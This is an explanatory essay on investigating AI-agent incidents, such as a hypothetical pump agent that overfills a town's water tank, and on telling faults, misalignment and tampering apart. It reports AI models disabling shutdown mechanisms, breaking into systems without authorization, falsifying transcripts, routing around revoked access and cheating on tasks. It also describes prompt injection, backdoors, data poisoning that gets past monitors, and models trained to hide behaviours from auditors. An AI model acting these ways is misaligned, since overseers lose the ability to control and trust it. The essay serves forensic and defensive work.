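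These cases mean that an agent's written claim to be under attack gives a plant investigator reason to look for an attacker but doesn't show that there was one.

In a third case, models solving math problems disabled their shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow the shutdown. They did this because it was unclear whether allowing the shutdown or finishing the problems took priority. The behavior disappeared when researchers specified that the shutdown instruction came first.

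The researchers chose the ten cases to make a point, so the list doesn't show how often alarming behavior is innocent. Some of the explanations also aren't very reassuring. For example, Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions because its drive to finish the user's task outweighed its concern about the risks. An AI controller with that trait could wreck a pump without intending harm.

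Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) describes several real incidents in which Claude models got into computer systems without permission or took other unauthorized actions online. It attributes them partly to poor security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

### Finding an outsider's influence

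The same experiments could help find an outsider's influence. If the agent at the town's waterworks overfilled the tank because of a hidden line in a work order, the overfilling should stop when investigators delete that work order and rerun the night. If the agent was trying to improve its supply statistics, deleting the work order should make little difference, but removing the statistics from its instructions should change what it does.

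The essay also recommends restarting a long run from different points to find the step that caused the behavior. If the agent usually overfills the tank when restarted after opening a certain document, but not when restarted before opening it, investigators know to examine that document. This works less well for a backdoor, whose trigger may look like ordinary text.

It is unclear how reliably investigators could tell a manipulated agent from a misaligned one. The essay outlines a test of a similar ability. Two agents each send $500 to the wrong person, whose email address is one letter different from a friend's. One agent has a secret instruction to do so. The other was only paying back the friend, but the researchers edited its record so that the wrong address appears throughout. A good forensic report should incriminate the first agent and clear the second. The researchers tried a rough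 version of this test but do not report the results.

### The records an investigation needs

To rerun an incident, the essay says, investigators need at least the full transcript and snapshots of the files the agent could see. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give a longer list, based on three types of cause:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent and stay the same from one use to the next. They include its training data, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools.
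- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular situation, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a web page with a prompt injection.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. Ezell and colleagues use the term for visible flaws in behavior, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

A single incident can involve system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. If the pump agent obeyed an instruction hidden in a work order, the system factor might be scaffolding that failed to filter the order, the contextual factor would be the order itself, and the cognitive error would be treating its text as a command. But these categories don't separate accidents from attacks. Poisoned training data and accidentally unrepresentative data are both system factors, and planted instructions and unclear ones are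 both contextual factors.

Ezell and colleagues applied the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. From public information, they could identify the malicious email and the missing filters as causes, but they could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or had recognized it as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and details of Microsoft's defenses.

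An investigation at the waterworks would face the same problem, because the utility would hold only some of the records. The table applies Ezell and colleagues' list to the pump. They do not discuss industrial plants, so the right-hand column is an inference that applies to a utility renting its model from an AI company.

| Record | What it could show | Who would probably have it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings, work orders and other material the agent received | Whether it received a false reading or a hidden instruction | The utility, if its software saves them |
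| The agent's written reasoning | Why it kept the pump on | The developer, and the utility only if the developer shares it |
| Commands, tool responses and error messages | What the agent did and what happened next | The utility |
| Passwords and permissions given to the agent | Whether it went beyond its authority | The utility |
| Scaffolding code and its change log | Whether a filter failed or a recent update caused the problem | The company that built the agent |
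| Exact model version and settings | Which model to run again | The developer, and perhaps the utility |
| Training data and methods | Whether training taught the behavior, by accident or through poisoning | The developer |

The utility could therefore probably check for a false reading or a hidden instruction by itself, but it would usually need the developer's help to tell a mistake from misalignment. If it ran an openly available model on its own computers, it would also have the model and its full reasoning, but probably not the training data.

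Some of these records may be deleted soon after they are made. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. A utility might want such an agreement to keep details of its plant private. But at Petro Rabigh, the intruders were discovered after a second shutdown, about two months after the first. If records had been kept for only 30 days, those from the first shutdown would have been deleted by then.

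Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer where an incident is more likely or would be more serious. Their examples are agents that give financial advice or use a customer's accounts, and the recommendation should also apply to an agent that runs a water supply.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Model forensics depends on a model's written reasoning more than ordinary monitoring does. A monitor checks for something chosen in advance, such as whether an agent is about to break a rule. An investigator often doesn't know what to look for until the reasoning suggests an explanation, as Kimi's complaints about the work did.

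The model's reasoning can also be misleading. In the funding-email study, many reasons for the warnings appeared in Kimi K2.5's reasoning, but the most frequent one did not have the largest measured effect. An investigator who ranked the causes by how often they appeared would have put the wrong one first.

Training can make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence of why it misbehaved. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating to get a higher score can lead it to hide its bad behavior. Someone who read only the reasoning might then think the model had improved. A utility using such a model would probably not know about the penalty unless the developer disclosed it.

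Silence in an agent's reasoning is also hard to interpret because the agent may understand something without writing it down. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misaligned agents, applies four yes-or-no questions to an agent's reasoning, including whether it shows awareness of a threat and of an opportunity to misbehave. The questions are useful because some agents act without any apparent understanding of their situation. But an agent that understood its situation and wrote nothing about it would get the same answers as one that did not understand.

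*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) distinguishes a false belief about the situation, a preference for a bad outcome, and a failure to turn sound beliefs and preferences into the right action. In the last case, the pump agent would correctly believe that the water was above 3 meters, prefer to keep it lower, and run the pump anyway. This is neither a clear mistake nor clear misalignment, so an investigator who had to choose between the two could easily misclassify it.

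When the written reasoning is missing or suspect, investigators can try interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity. Researchers have found information about an agent's surroundings encoded in this activity. In principle, this could help show whether the pump agent's internal activity encoded the high water level, even if its written reasoning didn't mention it.

However, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that much interpretability research has studied small cases, such as a single piece of reasoning, rather than long runs of many agent actions. The essay also warns that one part of a model may drive an action while another part represents that action as wrong. In that case, evidence that the pump agent recognized its action as wrong would not show that this recognition affected what it did.

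Interpretability may still give an investigator hypotheses to test by changing the agent's surroundings, even when the reading of the model's internal activity is uncertain. But it should probably not be the only evidence against a model, or the only evidence that clears it.

### Rerunning a night at the waterworks

Even a good hypothesis is hard to test if investigators cannot repeat the event. Language models vary from one run to the next, so a single rerun proves little. Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 13 percent of runs, and at that rate, ten reruns would show no cheating about a quarter of the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of UK AISI's tests.

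The coding task was easy to repeat because the researchers could restore the same files each time. Investigators can't restore the waterworks in the same way, because the tank has since drained and the weather has changed. They could feed the agent the recorded readings, but these would no longer reflect its actions once it gave a different command. If the agent switched the pump off at 3 meters this time, the recording would still show the water rising.

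The essay suggests that language models could simulate the responses of any live outside services an agent used. A plant may have something better, an engineering simulator like the one the Yokkaichi controller first trained on. But a simulator contains only the faults that people have added to it. If a jammed float caused the flood and nobody knew, the simulated float would rise with the water and the agent would stop the pump. That would suggest the cause lay outside the agent, but the agent might also just behave better in a simulator.

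Models sometimes treat a test differently from real work. According to the essay, researchers found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated test environments as puzzles to solve by unconventional means, or as simulations without consequences. An agent that treated the simulated pump this way might overfill the tank there but not at the real plant. Kimi K2.5, however, behaved almost the same in the funding-email task whether or not it mentioned that it might be in a test.

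Models can also make the opposite error and mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. To interpret their actions, an investigator needs to know whether they believed what they were told throughout the test.

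Even in a perfect copy of the waterworks, a change can affect more than the investigator intends. Deleting the suspicious work order would remove its hidden line, but might also remove a genuine request to fill the tank before a hot day. The agent would then pump less, and the investigator could wrongly blame the hidden line. Removing only that line would be a better test.

### METR's case for outside investigators

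Developers have the best access to their models but also the most to lose from a damaging conclusion. Ezell and colleagues warn that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings and may not use the best methods of causal analysis. METR wants AI companies to record incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the most serious ones.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the questions METR wants answered. Some are about the misbehavior, such as whether the agent deceived people, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. Others are about the cause, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's planned remedy would work.

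Investigators would need access to the models and their training data, complete transcripts, and interviews with staff. For the most thorough inquiries, METR also suggests experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR proposes shorter initial inquiries to publish the basic facts sooner.

The public record gives investigators limited help. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases, but companies often published so little about a case that METR found it hard to interpret. METR also cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept private. Of the 44 cases, 25 involve both overreach and deception, but none involve an agent effectively disabling monitoring or erasing evidence from its logs. OpenAI's agents later falsified parts of their transcripts, so future investigators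 can't assume that records are intact.

Anthropic's investigation shows how outside scrutiny can help. In July 2026, the company reported three break-ins by its models after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, it found some that the search had missed, and these revealed a fourth break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It might have found the missed transcripts even without METR's review.

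Giving outside investigators access doesn't by itself let the public check their findings. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which dealt with a different subject, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers have to trust its judgment of evidence they can't see.

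A power company or waterworks would have its own reasons to keep records private, since describing how its control system failed could help an attacker. METR's proposal covers information held by AI companies. Investigating the overfilled tank would also require the utility's work orders and logs, and someone would have to inspect the float.

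## Looking for signs that a model was tampered with

If reruns suggested that an outsider had made the town's pump agent overfill the tank, investigators would still have to find what the outsider had changed. A hidden instruction should be somewhere in the material the agent read, and a changed system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, is also text that investigators can read. But the outsider could have altered the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses, and nobody can spot a backdoor by reading those. Poisoned training data also takes effect through the weights, but the clearest evidence of it is in the data.

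### Injected text and changed prompts

Text is easy to check if someone saved it. Comparing the system prompt from the night of the flood with a dated copy of the approved prompt takes seconds and shows any change, though not who made it.

A hidden line among thousands of work orders and web pages is harder to find. *MechAudit-40* (2026) presents a method for detecting the line's effect inside the model by recording the model's internal activity during a single run and checking whether it differs from that of normal runs. The method covers several kinds of attack, including prompt injection, poisoned documents in a collection the model searches, and backdoor triggers. Researchers had mostly tested earlier methods of this type on one kind of attack or one model design.

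Investigators could use an alarm to identify which run to examine. But the method probably shares a weakness with the anomaly detectors that monitor plant data, because an agent that hasn't been tampered with might also show unusual internal activity when faced with a jammed float and contradictory work orders. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a utility that rents its model would not have.

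### Backdoors in the weights

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a program in 2020 to find backdoors, which it calls Trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to look for one in a finished model. Weight analysis searches the weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, but in large ones the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backward to find an input that activates the backdoor. It needs far more computing power but was arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as the models got larger.

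Reese and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting tampering in large language models, because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and there are too many possible inputs to search.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) is more encouraging. It describes research toward a practical scanner. Because models tend to memorize training data, the scanner tries to extract poisoned training examples from the model, then ranks fragments that recur in them as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. This is a good result, but 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still flag none of 13 about a quarter of the time. The scanner is also mainly for fixed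 triggers, and the models in the test had at most 14 billion weights.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered only the scanner's sampling step, but it suggests that triggers without a fixed wording will be much harder to recover.

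Investigators may not need to know the trigger if they can detect the moment it takes effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work on probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes detected when a backdoored test model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Some of the probes worked even though their training examples did not include the trigger.

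*LLM Forensics* (2026) found features in a model's internal activity that almost perfectly distinguished prompts containing a trigger from other prompts. But the researchers already knew the trigger, and some of these features did not control the model's behavior. A feature that appears whenever the pump agent misbehaves could therefore help locate a trigger without causing the misbehavior.

### AuditBench

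A tampered model may misbehave without a narrow trigger. It might flatter every user, or slightly favor one country whenever policy comes up. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an AI agent can find such behaviors without knowing what to look for.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some versions withhold information from users who might harm animals, some give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and some subtly favor Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned their behavior from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from invented documents that describe it. The researchers then trained all of the models not to confess. For half of the models, they used a stronger method, KTO, which explicitly penalizes confessions.

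The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

Three of the tools change how the agent prompts the model. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. With user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. With prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of the model's answer. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested a version of each tool in which another AI model writes many varied prompts at once.

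| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| Conversations from Petri, an existing auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

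The automatic prompts helped because the agent was bad at using the tools on its own. It never used text completion in two thirds of the audits where it could have. With automatic prompts, user sampling was especially good at exposing the favoritism toward Anthropic. The models wrote messages from users who said they worked there, which led the agent to compare how the models treated staff of different AI companies. The agent found this favoritism in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on the models with the weaker training against confessing, but rarely did so with chat alone.

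Tools that read or change a model's internal activity helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these, the five internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. One of them, a sparse autoencoder, breaks internal activity down into features that people can interpret. In a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, it revealed features related to AI governance, and the agent found the bias in 8 of 16 audits, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. On models with KTO training, the internal tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

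Steering toward honesty lowered the success rate because the models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. If investigators steered a pump agent this way and it confessed, the confession would be poor evidence that the pump agent was misaligned or that anyone had tampered with it.

The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and with KTO. The average success rate on them was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A competent attacker would presumably try to produce a model like these, so the best tool's 58 percent is probably too optimistic for real tampering. But the auditor, Haiku 4.5, was a small model even in 2025, and a stronger one might use the tools better.

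All 56 models had a hidden behavior, and the agent always had to make ten guesses. The success rates therefore don't show how often the agent would wrongly report tampering, which an investigator would need to know before relying on its answer.

### Self-reports and retraining

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe the behaviors it has learned. The auditing agent succeeded on 59 percent of AuditBench audits when it used this add-on. Shenoy and colleagues report 53 percent for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58 percent for theirs, so the improvement may be small.

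The add-on also worked on models altered by a realistic kind of attack, in which covert fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) taught them to give encoded answers to harmful requests. It identified the loss of refusals at least once in seven of nine such models, but it never mentioned the encoding.

Its false alarms are a bigger concern. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on two models that deliberately underperform on some tests. It reported this kind of behavior in 33.0 percent of their responses, but also in 15.8 percent of responses from AuditBench models that don't do this. It is therefore only about twice as likely to report the behavior in a response from a model that has it as in one from a model that doesn't.

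*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model has a suspected behavior. Researchers train between 3 and 25 percent of the model's weights to produce the behavior and count the training steps this takes. A model that already has the behavior needs fewer steps. The method separated seven AuditBench models from the clean model they were based on, but the investigator has to guess the behavior first. It also applies to hidden behaviors that nobody planted, so a positive result wouldn't be evidence of tampering.

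### Comparing a model with its earlier version

If the utility has kept the version of the model it originally approved, investigators can look for what has changed since. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that two versions give to every possible next token. For a text $x$ and a token $v$, they calculate

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\mathrm{FT}}(x) - \ell^v_{\mathrm{B}}(x)$$

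where $\ell^v_{\mathrm{B}}(x)$ is the score from the original model and $\ell^v_{\mathrm{FT}}(x)$ is the score from the fine-tuned one. They do this at many points in ordinary web text and count which tokens most often get the largest increases. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about cake baking may give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else.

When researchers planted biases in models, one pass of this method found tokens related to about a third of the biases, without testing for any particular one. It also picked up traces unrelated to a model's behavior. In one model, a group of boosted tokens in capital letters came from the headings of the training documents. Such accidental traces could help investigators match a model to the data used to change it.

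How well a comparison works depends on how the model learned the behavior. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested a method that isolates the main direction in which the weights changed. The method did much better than previous methods on AuditBench models trained on documents, but barely better than the baseline on those trained on conversations.

Comparing model weights can also give misleading results. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) presents TRACE, which looks for signs of harmful fine-tuning in weight changes. On backdoored models its average AUROC was 0.232, meaning it usually rated the backdoored model as safer than the harmless one. Its AUROC reached 0.721 when it had a backdoor reference, but a utility facing a new kind of backdoor would have no such reference.

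All these comparisons assume that the earlier version was clean. If someone tampered with the model before the utility approved it, both versions contain the backdoor and the comparison may not reveal it. Shenoy and colleagues tested a similar case with their add-on, which reported two planted behaviors in 22 and 26 percent of responses when the behaviors were new, but in only 8 and 10 percent when the original model already had them.

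### Tracing a behavior to training data

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* starts from a harmful behavior in OLMo 2 7B, whose developers released versions from several stages of training. After one stage, the model often complied with harmful requests it had previously refused, as long as the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

Goodfire measured how the model's internal activity differed between the new harmful answers and the old refusals. That training stage had used pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other, so Goodfire looked for pairs with a similar difference. The closest matches were pairs in which complying with a harmful request was marked as better than refusing it.

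To test whether these pairs caused the behavior, Goodfire repeated the training without them, and removed randomly chosen pairs as a control. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 63 percent, and swapping the two labels on the top pairs reduced them by 78 percent. Twenty AI models had generated the answers in the training data, and leaving out data from the worst four reduced harmful answers by 84 percent. Retraining gives better evidence of cause than a similarity score alone, but it requires the training data, the earlier version of the model and the means to retrain it. The developer of a commercial model would have all three, but an outside investigator would usually have none.

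An investigator who found thousands of training examples that reward a model for obeying harmful requests could easily mistake them for poisoning. Goodfire thinks such examples in OLMo's training data were systematically mislabeled, and nobody is known to have attacked OLMo.

A record that a training dataset passed screening is weak evidence that the dataset was harmless. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model for training data that would get past a monitor much like Anthropic's own but still leave a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, but it could practice against the monitor, which a real attacker might not be able to do. Such a monitor is also only one of several defenses that Anthropic uses.

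Testing a suspicious dataset by itself can also miss a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with little or no effect on its own can create a backdoor once a developer adds similar clean data. In one experiment, a small model trained only on the poisoned examples never showed the planted behavior of answering in German. With clean data added, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt contained the trigger. An investigator who trained a test model on the suspicious batch alone would have cleared it, so investigators need the whole training set, including the parts that nobody suspects.

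### Planted behavior and accidental behavior

These methods can show that a model has a hidden behavior, and sometimes which training data caused it, but not whether anyone intended it. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" Trojans by learning wrong shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit these Trojans much like planted ones. Microsoft also warns that either malicious changes or "benign failures" can make a model behave as if it had a backdoor.

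A developer's own safety work can also give a model a hidden behavior with a trigger, without any attacker. Clarke and colleagues tested inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on examples of cheating together with a system prompt that asks for it. They want the model to associate cheating with that prompt and behave well otherwise. When clean examples were mixed in, the rate of misaligned answers under that system prompt rose from 6.7 to 15.7 percent, but it didn't change under a normal one. A change to a system prompt can therefore matter even if the new text contains no harmful instruction.

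A behavior's content is also unreliable evidence of who planted it. For example, the AuditBench models that quietly favor Russia's interests came from a research team in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which released them publicly for other researchers to study. Investigators who found one of these models might well suspect Russia instead.

Some findings would be hard to explain as accidents. Stuxnet's checks for one plant's layout were strong evidence of sabotage, and a pump agent that misbehaved only after reading a meaningless string of characters would be similarly suspicious. But an agent that overfilled a tank whenever a work order mentioned hot weather could easily have learned this from ordinary data. A careful attacker would prefer a trigger that looks accidental, so finding one doesn't rule out an attack.

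### Hashes, signatures and logs

Evidence of who changed a model has to come from outside the model. Reese and colleagues recommend several defenses, including checks on where models and data come from. They also say that no single organization can fully vet the outside datasets and models it uses.

The simplest record is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one of the model's weights produces a different hash. If the hash of the utility's model file matches the one the developer published, the utility almost certainly has the file the developer released. A match all but rules out tampering during delivery or on the utility's server, but it doesn't show that the file was safe when the developer released it.

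Tampering can cause a mismatch, but so can an approved update or a damaged download. At Petro Rabigh, the mismatch between the safety controllers' program and the engineers' copy was an early sign of tampering, but investigators needed the firewall logs to trace it to an outsider. Investigators of the pump agent would also have to check its model from a clean computer, because an infected one can hide changes, as computers infected with Stuxnet did from engineers. A matching file on disk doesn't prove that the same weights were running in memory. A utility that rents its model has no file to check and depends on the developer's records.

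A digital signature is evidence of who released a file. The developer signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved this exact file, but that person may have stolen the key. Some versions of Stuxnet, for example, used stolen certificates.

Logs of training data and changes can show when a behavior appeared. If the developer has kept old versions of the model, investigators can test each one, find the first that misbehaves, and examine what changed just before it. Goodfire used saved versions of OLMo this way to narrow its search to one stage of training. For a rented pump agent, the log should also cover the system prompt and every switch to a new model version, because the prompt or the model could have changed on the night of the flood.

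If an intruder or a dishonest employee had compromised the developer, the hash could still match, the signature could still be genuine, and the log could list the poisoned data as an approved addition from a known account. Whoever controlled the developer's systems might also have rewritten the log, so copies held by data suppliers or customers would be better evidence. Even an accurate log would identify only an account, and investigators would have to find out who had used it. In the 2015 attack on Ukrainian power companies, for example, the intruders had apparently logged in with real staff passwords.

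## How the suspected cause changes the response

In spring 2025 RAND, a US policy research institute, began running an exercise in which groups of players advise the president about a deadly cyberattack that nobody can attribute. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, each with different players.

The players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. In the first turn, an attack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents under nobody's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories, for unknown reasons.

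### China, terrorists or a rogue AI

The players' choices in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread.

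The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help. If the president had guessed wrong and mobilized, then learned about the AI agents a week later, the United States would have lost time and China would probably have been much less willing to cooperate.

The players said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them toward more aggressive and preventive action, even if that action was disruptive.

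Players also looked for steps worth taking whatever the cause, which Smith and colleagues call no-regret responses. These included strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. Players in all four runs also wanted to shut down vulnerable equipment but doubted the government could do this selectively. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, since an attacker who controlled a machine's software might disable a software switch.

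To choose among the other options, the players wanted a fast way to find out where the AI agents came from, who owned them, and whether the attack was accidental or intentional. They thought this would require capturing and studying copies of the AI model. Most people with the necessary skills work at AI companies, and the government would also need information from the owners of the affected networks. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July 2026, when OpenAI held the records that could identify its intruder.

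### What the exercise can show

RAND counted 50 participants across the four runs. Seventeen were current or former government officials, 11 of them in a single run, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each run lasted two hours, and the organizers made small changes to the scenario between runs. RAND staff then identified the common themes from written notes.

The exercise is decent evidence of what informed people would want to know in such a crisis, but much weaker evidence of how a government would behave, because the players faced no real consequences. It also can't show that faster attribution leads to better decisions, because no group could attribute the attack in the first turn. RAND has suggested giving players that ability in future runs.

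The second turn was also unrealistically clear, because players were told as fact that AI agents were responsible. In Oldsmar, officials still disagreed about the cause two years after the event.

A later set of exercises suggests that knowing the attacker would not remove all the delay. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The scenario specified that criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials still spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding, because they had no agreed threshold for calling an AI incident a national crisis. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was.

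### Repairs that miss the cause

A waterworks manager has less to decide than a president, but can also choose a response that fits the wrong cause. Ahsan and colleagues warn that operators who mistake an attack for a fault often respond ineffectively and leave the system more vulnerable. The table applies this reasoning to the AI agent that overfilled the town's tank. Its contents are inferred from how the causes work, because there is no public record of anyone responding to such an incident at a plant.

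| Response | What it could end | What it could leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the level sensor | A jammed float | An outsider who forges readings after they leave the sensor |
| Restart the agent from a saved copy | A temporary software fault | An intruder with a working password, or a backdoor in the saved copy |
| Change all passwords | An intruder's use of a stolen password | A misaligned agent, or a hidden instruction in a work order |
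| Withdraw the agent | Misalignment, a misunderstood goal or a hidden instruction | A jammed float, or a thief who logs in as an operator |

Changing passwords is especially ineffective against a misaligned agent, because the utility has to give the agent the new ones for it to keep running the pump. OpenAI revoked its agents' passwords in July 2026, and within days the agents reached the internet by another route.

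Withdrawing the agent has the opposite weakness, because a thief with an operator's password can still work the pump. Staff may also be less alert because they think they have removed the cause. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 31 percent of industrial cyber incidents in a 2026 SANS survey involved compromised credentials that office and plant systems shared.

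If the utility mistakes a fault for an attack, it might disconnect its network, rebuild its computers and replace every password because of one jammed float. Recovery from real attacks is often slow. Hoffman, writing for SANS, notes that almost 20 percent of industrial incidents in its 2025 survey took more than a month to remediate. The utility could lose weeks to the same process without fixing the float.

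Mistaking an attack for an accident is probably worse than the reverse in most cases, because an intruder can adapt to the repair. But staff can respond to both possible causes on the same night by inspecting the float, changing the passwords and taking the agent off the pump. A wrong diagnosis does the most harm when staff stop after the first repair that seems to work.

The evidence needed for a diagnosis often doesn't exist. According to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, 30 percent of the incidents that Dragos responded to in 2025 began with a hunch that something was wrong. In most cases, nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm a cyberattack. Dragos has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells the monitoring that would have recorded the data, but investigators also lost evidence after the first Petro Rabigh shutdown and at the smaller Polish plant. A utility may therefore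 have to decide when to trust its equipment again without ever learning what happened.

### The same model in another town

The suspected cause also determines who else needs to respond. A jammed float affects only one town, but a backdoor or a harmful goal in the model's weights is a reason for other towns to stop their pumps, because every site that runs the same weights has the same defect. SANS similarly notes that an attacker who compromises an ordinary industrial supplier may gain leverage over dozens of operators.

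Agents running the same model at other sites won't necessarily misbehave, though. A backdoor activates only when its trigger is present, and a harmful decision does damage only where the agent has permission to carry it out. Most of the OpenAI agents on the message board ran on the same research model, but not all of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. If the pump agent floods one town, other towns using the same model should still check their agents quickly.

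In a prompt injection attack, the work order with the hidden instruction may exist in only one town, but every copy of the model shares the tendency to follow such instructions. An outsider who succeeded once could therefore send the same text to other utilities.

A second copy of the same model is also a poor backup for the utility's agent, because a defect in the weights affects both copies.

Removing a suspect supplier's technology from many sites at once may not be practical. SANS asked respondents what would happen if their main automation vendor disappeared the next day. Hinton reports that 10 percent could operate indefinitely, while 58 percent would have to shut down or would be unable to operate within a year. For 42 percent, changing vendors would take one to three years. These answers concern whole automation systems, and an AI agent should be much easier to remove if conventional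 controls remain underneath it.

### Official advice on falling back

Keeping those controls is a central recommendation of *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance that covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure security agency, published it in December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries.

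The agencies advise operators to make sure any process run by AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control. Operators should set performance and safety thresholds in advance, and switch to a non-AI system when the AI's outputs fall below them. They should also add steps for bypassing or replacing the AI to their existing safety and incident response procedures. Google's data center controls already had such a fallback in 2018.

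If the pump agent keeps pumping above 3 meters, the utility can go back to a PLC with a fixed setpoint without first diagnosing whether the agent was confused, misaligned or following a hidden instruction. The switch would not help with the jammed float or a forged reading, because the PLC would receive the same false level.

The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control when no person takes part in the decision. They warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If the AI is changing the control logic itself, they suggest requiring a person to intervene at certain points, triggered for example by a safety threshold or a reading from another sensor. They judge that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT. The pump agent should therefore never replace the separate switch that cuts the power at 3.7 meters.

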